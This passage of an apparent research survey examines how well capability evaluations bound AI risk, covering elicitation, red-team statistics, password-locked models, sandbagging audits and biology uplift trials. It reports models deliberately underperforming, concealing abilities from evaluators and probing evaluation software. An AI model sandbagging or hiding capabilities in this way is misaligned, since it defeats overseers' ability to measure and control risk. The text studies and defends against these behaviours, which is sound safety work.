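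Developers also use today's results to decide that it is safe to go on training. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions behind that decision. For example, some warning-sign skill must exist, it must appear before the dangerous skill, and the gap in training compute between the two must be wide enough for evaluators to notice the warning sign in time. The two skills could instead appear together if they share a cause. Barnett and Thiergart are most hopeful about the assumption that evaluators could track the inputs that raise capability, provided developers report them honestly. They want developers to publish and defend all seven assumptions, outside experts to review them, and regulators to be able to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

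### Standing in for the user and for the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, by Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure, builds a similar or easier task, draws out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates back to the original measure.

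Elicitation uses stand-ins for two things the developer can't test directly before deployment. A red team, people who try to get dangerous results out of the model, stands in for real attackers, and a version of the model prepared for testing stands in for the deployed one. The bound holds only if each stand-in is at least as dangerous as what it replaces. The tested model may not be, because something in real use could bring out behavior that never appeared in the test.

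A common way to prepare the model is to train it to help with everything, including dangerous requests, and then prompt it. To conclude that this draws out the full capability, a developer needs three claims:

- It has listed all the ways in which the model might underperform. Clymer mentions deliberate underperformance, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating what a human would do.
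- The training removed most of them. This is plausible for an aversion to harm if the training included some dangerous tasks, but less so for a problem that never showed up in training.
- Those that remain are unlikely.

A developer can instead fine-tune the model on practice tasks that resemble the test. The developer then has to claim that any underperformance on the test also occurs on the practice tasks, that the training signal penalises it there, and that training removes it.

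Any claim in either chain could be false. If a developer were 90% sure of each of three independent claims, it could be only 73% sure that all three are true. The test score is the same whether or not the claims are true, so it can't raise that figure.

### Ordinary failures of elicitation

Clymer worries less about models that scheme against their training than about what he calls more boring failures, such as having too few training samples. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that the task is in the test half, in which case training does not address the underperformance.

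Human demonstrations can also be worse than the model's own way of working. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants did. An agent trained to copy the humans might give up a strategy that suits it and score lower. The developer could then mistake that score for the model's limit.

Training on human ratings has a similar weakness, because raters who can't tell the model's best work from its second best can't reward the difference. Raters can compensate with extra effort, since a person can spend a week judging or constructing something that an agent produced in five minutes, but this stops working when a model becomes much better than its raters.

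Training may leave rare shortfalls in place because they barely affect the average score. If a model underperforms on 2 of 1,000 practice tasks, fixing both would raise its average by at most 0.2 points. But if being able to do any one of the 1,000 tasks is enough to cross the threshold, those two may determine the result.

Models may gain some abilities without direct training. A model that learned to pick up new skills over a few days might also be able to do so over a month, even though its developer has no practical way to train it on month-long runs. Fine-tuning would then be a poor way to elicit the month-long ability.

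A few examples are usually enough to remove a simple habit, as developers have found with refusals, and Clymer expects the same of other simple causes of underperformance. When a model lacks a strategy, however, a few examples can help only if somebody already knows the strategy. These arguments are mostly conceptual, and Clymer regards the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question.

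### When the model may not be trying

Larger budgets, better scaffolds and fine-tuning rely on the model using them, and a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, may not. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from safety-motivated refusal. A sandbagging model might keep holding back even during training meant to draw out the capability, and the developer would then see scores level off below the model's real limit.

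Clymer thought that the models available when he wrote could not sandbag in a targeted way. He suggested that a developer could support such a claim by showing that the model can't come up with the idea, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, or that it fails hard tasks and passes easy ones as expected. The first is probably harder to show now, because AISI and METR have caught recent models looking for hidden answers and probing the evaluation software. The other two are still useful, but only for skills that developers can predict well. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which some models strategically underperformed without being told to, and describes methods for detecting sandbagging as underdeveloped.

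This doubt has already come up in a dispute over a real safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth it would need to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that sandbagging would produce the same low scores, so the results are only lower bounds on the model's abilities. It also calls the reasoning circular, because a model with even modest strategic awareness would have both the means and a motive to hide that awareness.

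The circularity is a problem when the test measures the skill needed for sandbagging. A biology test doesn't have this problem, provided the developer has separate evidence that the model isn't holding back.

The review also compares AI with other systems that could cause severe harm, for which engineers often have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. No known method can show this with black-box testing alone, which looks only at inputs and outputs. When no failure occurs in $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so showing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. Few claims about AI could meet that standard, but this is a better reason to look for other kinds of evidence than to disregard tests.

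### What an evaluator can tell apart

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) tries to prove part of this formally. The theory groups the inputs that the model can't tell apart, does the same for the evaluator, and calls each grouping a partition. It assumes that a system's reply depends only on what the system perceives of the input, and that the system remembers nothing between tests.

Let $P_M(x)$ be what the model perceives of an input $x$, and $P_E(x)$ what the evaluator perceives. The model is at least as sharp as the evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. There is then a function $h$ with

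$$P_E(x) = h\bigl(P_M(x)\bigr),$$

so the model has enough information to work out what the evaluator sees. Now take a weaker system that sees only as much as the evaluator does and replies $g(P_E(x))$. The sharper model can reply $g(h(P_M(x)))$, which is the same reply to every input, and no evaluator who looks only at replies can tell the two systems apart.

The theory also covers a model that cannot tell some inputs apart. If it confuses two inputs that need different answers, it gives both the same answer and gets at least one wrong, so an evaluator can expose the confusion by testing both.

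Mahran gives the example of a judge who marks worked solutions only by their final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer and a model that reads only the answer can give replies that look identical to this judge. A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 fails on one of those two digits. If a second judge reads the reasoning, a cooperative model can show that it also reads the reasoning, but a model that conceals this ability still looks just like one that lacks it.

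A pass therefore shows that the model can draw at least the distinctions the evaluator draws. Unless the model is cooperating, a failure doesn't show that it can't draw one of them. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behavior alone has to assume the model is cooperating.

The theorem proves less than this conclusion may suggest. It shows that a suitable imitation exists, but not that a real model could work it out or would use it. It also concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. A system that copies its input can tell every input apart and may still be useless at the task. Finally, the theorem covers only a fixed model. Fine-tuning produces a different model, which may reveal abilities that prompts could not, as experiments on models with known hidden abilities have shown.

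### How far a clean result can move belief

Testing cannot prove an upper limit on a capability, but that does not settle how much a failed attempt to elicit the capability should reassure anyone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bounds this reassurance with the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change belief under a fixed testing budget.

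The calculation compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful outputs: an elevated rate $p_1$ and an acceptable rate $p_0$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the rate is elevated change by the factor

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

A factor $\Lambda$ of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and a smaller factor makes the elevated rate less likely. For results that point towards safety, the ceiling is the largest $|\log_2 \Lambda|$ the budget allows. It is measured in bits, and each bit halves the odds of the elevated rate. With a fixed set of prompts, the clean result reaches this ceiling.

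If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.77, which is 0.38 bits of evidence. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one only from 50% to about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the factor is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%. A set of prompts can therefore give good evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000 and the acceptable rate is half of that.

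The formula is optimistic in two ways. Prompts written from the same template aren't independent, and if they come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, 520 of them carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The formula also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If none of 520 prompts produces harmful output, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful output is 0.57% for similar prompts, but Kaur points out that this sets no limit for deployment unless something links the test prompts to deployment inputs.

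*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that black-box tests can't reliably determine whether a model has a behavior if they rarely sample the conditions that bring it out, even when testers adapt their questions as they go. If one test input in 10,000 had the relevant condition, a test of 520 inputs would have about a 5% chance of including it. Access to the model's internal workings can overcome this limit.

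### The strength of the team that found nothing

The same formula applies to a red team, with $q_1$ and $q_0$ in place of $p_1$ and $p_0$. Here $q_1$ is the chance that one complete campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and $q_0$ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur calculates that a failed campaign with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$ provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure is much weaker evidence.

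The model that solved 38 of 100 tasks would be over the threshold if the gap were more than 12 points. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance of such a gap and asks a team to look for it. If the team counts only genuine successes and uses only methods within the stated users' reach, it can't find a gap that doesn't exist, so $q_0 = 0$ and the factor is $1 - q_1$. The table shows the probability that the gap exists after the team fails to find it.

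| Chance that the team would find the gap if it existed | After one failed campaign | After two independent failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 10% | 47% | 45% |

The score is 38 in every row, but the strongest team's failure is much better evidence than the weakest's. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 0.01 or lower, starting from even odds. That would take 2 campaigns by the strongest team, 7 by the middle one and 44 by the weakest.

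Those campaigns have to be independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run one trial. Two teams that share a scaffold and a set of techniques are not fully independent either.

A developer can't calculate $q_1$ from the test result alone, but can estimate it by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result of doing so. The estimate would also be too high if the target model, unlike the reference, held back when it detected a test. If the claim is that no procedure could elicit the capability, more clean results of this kind provide little evidence for it, because they would look the same even if an unknown technique worked.

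### Comparing the red team with the likely misusers

A threshold usually doesn't require the red team to find everything that anyone could ever get from the model. If the threshold concerns a stated class of users, the red team only has to do at least as well as those users. Clymer thinks this comparison is fairly straightforward for a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

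Elicitation techniques improve after release, but the red team can read the same published research as the terrorists. The developer can therefore treat a changing deployment as a series of stationary ones and repeat the test as techniques improve. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that such an assessment is possible in principle. Evaluators have an advantage over the public when only they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook an important threat or under-elicit the model, and evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the weights. They also doubt that evaluators can match a state with large resources and specialised expertise. Such a state's capabilities are themselves hard to judge, because that information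 is classified and public sources support only limited inferences.

The size of a group only roughly predicts what it will discover. Suppose 10,000 users each have a 0.01% chance of finding a particular technique, and 100 professional red-teamers each have a 0.5% chance. If their efforts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one user finds it and a 39% chance that at least one red-teamer does. Most of the users would mean no harm, and once one of them published the technique, the red team could retest with it. Until the red team retested, malicious users could be using a technique it had not tested.

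When the threshold concerns a model acting on its own, the red team has no group of people to compare its abilities with when deciding whether to stop. A larger red team may still find more. The developer also needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

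## Can the gap be measured where the true capability is known?

To measure how much an elicitation method misses, an evaluator needs a model whose ability is already known. Researchers make such models by deliberately hiding an ability, then test how much of it they can recover without the key that unlocks it.

### How to hide an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) collects answers to the same kind of problem from a strong model and a much weaker one, then trains the strong model on the mixture. The strong model learns to give the strong answers when the prompt contains a certain string of text, the password, and to copy the weak answers otherwise. In the coding experiments, the strong model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the weak one about 1 billion.

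The locked model looks weak to anyone without the password, but its makers can type the password and see what the same weights can do. If it scores $y_0$ without the password and $y_p$ with it, the hidden gap is $y_p - y_0$. An outsider who raises the score to $y_e$ without the password has recovered the share

$$R = \frac{y_e - y_0}{y_p - y_0}.$$

If the model scores 38% without the password and 53% with it, and an outsider reaches 50%, the outsider has recovered 12 of the 15 points, or 80%. With only 100 tasks, this share would be very uncertain, because the 12-point gain has a standard error of about 7 points if the two tests are independent. Researchers therefore usually hide abilities that make a large difference to the score.

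Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The password score therefore represents what users could get by prompting alone.

### What brought the ability back

The team locked models on code, maths problems, explanations of bugs, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It then fine-tuned them without the password. For everything except MMLU, training on 4 good demonstrations worked about as well as training on 512, and one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. Demonstrations from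 one branch of maths also unlocked the other branches, even when each had its own password.

Fine-tuning sometimes fell short. On bug explanations, the models never reached their password scores, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference explanations closely. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got answers wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their password scores, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model that is better than the people who write its demonstrations.

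Training by trial and error also gave weaker results. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability on code and bug explanations. It did much worse on maths, where the locked model rarely gave a right answer to reward because it was imitating a model that was very poor at maths.

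These experiments provide little evidence about prompting, since the team made no special effort to build locks that resist it. A 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game*, compared prompting with fine-tuning and with activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that, in this benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities and steering could not, except on code generation, where only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

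### A test with blinded evaluators

In all of these studies, the researchers knew they were facing a locked model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the evaluators had to work without that knowledge. A red team prepared five models and locked two of them to imitate a much smaller model. One, Cedar, underperformed on nearly everything. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. To mislead the evaluators, the red team also trained two of the other three models to have odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer.

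The evaluators, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find the locked models by prompting them, reading transcripts and inspecting their internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly, and wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident anyone should deploy. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. The table includes some runs the researchers did after the game.

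| Method | Cedar | Oak, on hacking puzzles | Models without a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Smaller gains than two unlocked models | 8 points | Often as large as for the locked models |
| Training on one solution to the same kind of task | Above its password score every time | 35 points (the password gives 13) | 10 points in two cases |
| Training on one solution to a different kind of task | 17 points on hacking puzzles after one science question | Almost none | 10 points in one case |
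| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Training on a single solution to the right kind of task undid both locks. This helps an evaluator who can write such a solution and has permission to train the model. When nobody can demonstrate the dangerous task, an evaluator can only train on other tasks, and that failed against Oak's narrow lock.

Oak's result also shows a problem with the reference value. If the password score were the model's full ability, one demonstration would have recovered about 270% of the gap. Luck may have inflated the result, because the team picked the stage of training that scored highest on the evaluation itself. But with 78 puzzles, the standard error of a score is at most about 6 points, so luck can hardly explain the whole 22-point difference. Either the model was already under-elicited on these puzzles before it was locked,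 or the demonstration taught it something new. A demonstration certainly did teach something new on another task, tic-tac-toe. The opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win every game by copying the one it had seen.

The password therefore gives the exact size of the gap that the makers created, but not of any gap that existed before.

### Changing the model's internal state

Le and colleagues challenged the finding that steering fails. Steering usually adds a fixed push to a model's activations, the internal numbers mentioned above. Their method, reference-grafting, looks at the activations $h$ along a direction $v$ that separates the model's honest state from its underperforming one, and sets the value there to the one it has in the honest state, $t^*$:

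$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v.$$

This recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden gap on school science questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered 99%, 94% and 44% on three models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. It also worked on a model that had learned to fail through reinforcement learning, which scored 85% normally and 4% when the prompt suggested an evaluation.

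In one of these models, the value along $v$ was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Setting it to 0 recovered only 26% of the gap. Accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60% of the way to the unlocked state, then rose steeply and levelled off. If other kinds of effort work against a lock in the same way, a tester who gradually raises effort until scores stop rising could see a flat curve and stop just before the steep rise.

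Grafting needs only two to five pairs of honest and underperforming answers, and a direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. But an outside evaluator would struggle to use it because somebody has to know which answers are honest. The method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* has the same requirement. It compared the internal activity of four models told to underperform on MMLU with that of the same models answering honestly, then switched off the components that had changed most. This recovered suppressed accuracy in all four, by amounts that varied between models, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

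Success also depended on how the makers had hidden the ability. In Le and colleagues' experiments, prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced a different direction, and the direction from prompted models did not work on fine-tuned ones, or vice versa. Grafting failed completely against circuit breaking, a kind of training that diverts the model's activations afresh at every step. A 99% recovery rate on one kind of lock is therefore weak evidence about other kinds, and even weaker evidence about an ability that nobody locked.

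### Abilities that nobody hid

Ordinary under-elicitation may be harder to undo than a password lock. Developers first train a locked model to be good at the task, so the ability is easy to elicit. A lock that fine-tuning adds at the end may also be shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on tiny models that learned the lock from the start of training, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

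The bigger difference is that the password adds no tokens, tools or scaffold, which account for many of the largest gains in earlier sections. A method could recover all of a locked ability and still leave a model unable to finish a ten-hour task because its run stops at 2.5 million tokens. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore claim only that locked models can be used to test whether a method finds abilities that a prompt could have drawn out, not those that tools or further training could add.

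Fine-tuning ordinary models gives evidence about abilities that nobody hid. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares models that have had only their initial training with the same models after full fine-tuning. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance difference, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Changes that small could hardly store much new knowledge, so most of the ability was probably there already. However, the experiment starts from raw models, and a developer testing a finished product will usually have closed much of that gap. The best score from full fine-tuning could also be below the true capability if fine-tuning missed something, or above it if fine-tuning taught new skills.

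The unlocked models in the auditing game showed a similar effect. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on a reasoning benchmark after training on one solution to a coding problem, as much as it gained from a solution to one of the benchmark's own tasks. A coding solution can't have taught it the answers, so the training probably changed how it approached questions in general, which would make the gain a case of ordinary under-elicitation.

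Whether fine-tuning draws out an ability or teaches it matters to a threshold. If the stated users can only write prompts, points that come from teaching shouldn't count. If the developer plans to release the weights, both kinds count, but taught skills require more data and effort from an attacker. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell them apart by measuring how much information the model absorbs. Before training on each example, they record how surprised the model is by the right answer, in bits. Excess description length is the total of these surprises, minus what the trained model would need for the same number of new examples:

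$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell$ is the surprise at the answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the trained model's average surprise at the answers to new questions. If the surprise at four training answers is 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the trained model's average surprise at new answers is 1 bit, the model has absorbed 10 − 4 = 6 bits.

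*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more bits to reach a comparable level. In a case like Oak's, the measure could help an evaluator estimate how much of the 35 points the demonstration drew out. Early gains need careful interpretation, because Donoway and colleagues show that a model may at first be learning only the format of the answers. The measure also can't detect an ability that the training examples fail to bring out.

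### Testing the same model twice

A developer can avoid locks by keeping a model's weights fixed and testing it again later with better methods. In published results of this kind, METR's extra work on GPT-4 added 8 points, while Google's scaffold added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows. The METR figure compares two agents built by the same team, while the Google figure compares a bare benchmark test with a scaffold designed for the job. A developer would need to know which situation is closer to its own, and two results can't show what is typical.

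A comparison can't isolate the elicitation gap if the model changes along with the settings. *Frontier Lag*, the 2026 audit of academic papers, illustrates how weak settings could compound. If nine separate choices each kept 95% of a model's performance, 63% would remain, and if each kept 90%, only 39% would. An example that starts from a published coding score ends at about 12%, but four of its factors also swap in an older model. For example, the factor for a weaker scaffold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the apparent elicitation gap is a difference between models. The audit also assumes that the factors are independent, and describes this as a simplification.

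Testing the same weights on the same tasks gives a sharper estimate than comparing two separate tests. Suppose the example model solves 38 of 100 tasks at release and 53 a year later, having gained 20 tasks and lost 5. The standard error of the 15-point difference is

$$\sqrt{20 + 5 - \frac{(20-5)^2}{100}} \approx 4.8 \text{ points},$$

so the gap is between about 6 and 24 points. If the two scores came from different sets of 100 tasks, the standard error would be 7.0 and the range about 1 to 29.

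A retest can also be misleading. Solutions published after training can't be in the model's weights, but an agent with a web browser could look them up. The later score also combines the gap that existed at release with the effect of techniques invented afterwards. To separate the two, testers could run the model once with only the methods available at release and again with everything available now. Either run would give only a minimum for the gap.

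### Papers that leave out their settings

Nobody can repeat a test, or estimate how weak it was, without knowing how the testers ran it. *Frontier Lag* found that academic papers often leave this out. It audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, drawn from 112,303 records dated January 2022 to April 2026. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test. Online models change, so a paper without a date may not identify the system it tested.

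Readers who see only the abstract will often draw too broad a conclusion because, by the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts present their findings as about "AI" in general rather than particular models. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, the median lag was only 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may use newer models, or the audit's estimates of the missing dates may exaggerate the lag. The lag reflects the researchers' choice of model, so it doesn't measure an elicitation gap.

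The audit covers academic papers, so it doesn't show how well developers document their own threshold tests. It also doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change, because it relies on what they report and reruns none of their tests. However, McFadyen and colleagues found the same problem in benchmark papers, system cards and leaderboards, most of which gave no token limit. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for reporting model versions and settings. For a threshold test, the most useful additions would be the token limit, the full scaffold, the number of attempts, and the exact version of the weights.

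### Predictions that a later test can check

The argument over whether anyone can estimate the gap would be easier to settle if developers predicted it in public. At release, a developer would publish the score, the settings and an upper limit that it is 90% confident the gap won't exceed. A year later, an independent team with a stated budget would test the same weights on the same tasks. The developer would have to preserve that exact version unless it had published the weights.

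If the limits are sound, about one model in ten should exceed its limit. Testing ten models would reveal only a very poor forecaster. If the limits were sound, four or more misses (models that exceed their limits) would occur about 1% of the time, so that result would discredit the forecasts. But a developer whose limits fail 30% of the time would reach four misses in only 35% of such trials. With 30 models and a cut-off of seven misses, the check would catch that developer 84% of the time and wrongly reject a sound one less than 3% of the time. Few companies release 30 major models while their testing methods stay the same, so several developers would have to pool their predictions.

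The follow-up team also has to be good, because a weak team finds small gaps and makes every forecast look right. To test the team, an organiser could mix a few password-locked models into the set without saying which they are, as Taylor and colleagues did, and measure how much of the hidden ability the team recovers. If the team missed most of it, the organiser would discount its small gaps on the real models. Recovering nearly all of it would show that the team can remove locks of that kind, but the organiser would still need other evidence that the team could build a strong scaffold and had used enough tokens.

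## Do trials with novices and short deadlines understate misuse uplift?

In most capability tests, professional testers elicit the model's capabilities. When a threshold concerns help to novices, the study's participants do this instead, so their inexperience affects the measurement.

A human uplift trial works like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people from the class that the threshold names and split them at random. The treatment group gets the model and the internet, and the control group gets the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same tasks with the same deadline, and ideally the judges don't know who had the model. The researchers choose a primary endpoint in advance, the one outcome that decides the result. If a share $p_1$ of the treatment group and a share $p_0$ of the control group reach it, uplift can be a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio:

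$$p_1 - p_0, \qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

If success rises from 20% to 40%, the difference is 20 percentage points, the ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is about 2.7. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study design or the quantity estimated.

### What the trials found

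The first trials were small and used models that are now very old. RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). RAND used models from summer 2023, and the models' refusals hindered the participants. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 had 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the model added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was significant.

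The largest laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five laboratory tasks. The primary endpoint was completing a core sequence of three of those tasks. The treatment group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four of its 77 members (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

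Nine finishers are too few to show much, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. For a typical task, they estimate a ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the two upper limits agree by chance). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Other results suggest modest help. The treatment group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of the treatment group completed the cell-culture task, against 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059).

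Tasks done entirely on a computer show much larger gains. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours per task on eight sets of biology problems. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with several models. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and the plain ratio of 17% to 5% is about 3.4. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them answered most of the questions, alternating between working with and without the models by a fixed rule instead of at random.

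Developers also run trials before release. Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 found enough uplift in planning to contribute to stricter safeguards for that model. In a trial described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with a model averaged 0.64 on a planning exercise, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully viable. Gupta and colleagues describe a much larger trial by Amazon, with 527 non-experts in four domains. In each domain, one group wrote an attack plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day, another only wrote a plan without it, and a third used it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised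 plans. Only one domain met these criteria.

### Where the model's help gets lost

Novices with a model often do worse than the model alone. On a molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models scored 49% by themselves, while novices using models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. Many participants could have done better by copying the model's answer, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. But novices sometimes improve on the model's performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

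A laboratory trial has no such comparison, because a chatbot cannot do the bench work, but the participants' records can partly replace it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the treatment group by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The reanalysis concentrated on one task that begins with choices a participant can make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 people began the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, so a lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first appeared to. The other participants might have succeeded less often even with a workable plan, since people who find one may also be more careful at the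 bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models gave wrong advice and handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A wrong answer to a good question is a real limit of the model, and a trial should count it. But the failure is part of the elicitation gap if a more practised user would have asked a different question and got the right answer. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial with equally inexperienced participants could find more uplift.

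Everyone in the trial had only a four-hour introduction to language models, before the researchers assigned the groups. In the treatment group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Token use varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million per person, and heavier users did no better on cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that good results may require prompting skills that the participants didn't have. But people who are stuck probably ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from heavier use. Previous experience with biology or with language models made no detectable difference to uplift either (P = 0.27 and 0.12), though a trial this small could easily miss one. Because everyone received the same training, the trial cannot show what more training would have done.

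A short deadline can make a trial overstate or understate uplift, because it cuts off slow successes in both groups. Suppose novices without a model finish at a steady rate, with 6.6% done after eight weeks, and the model doubles that rate. Then 12.8% of the treatment group finish in that time, a ratio of 1.9. By the time half of the control group has finished, 75% of the treatment group has, so the ratio has fallen to 1.5 while the difference has grown from 6 percentage points to 25. If the model instead gets people past an obstacle they could never pass alone, both the ratio and the difference grow with time.

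Some evidence supports both patterns. The treatment group in the laboratory trial succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, which looks like a faster rate of progress. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best answers at intervals and found that, on most tests, scores with the models kept improving while scores without them barely changed. That looks more like an obstacle that the models helped participants get past. Neither study randomly assigned different deadlines.

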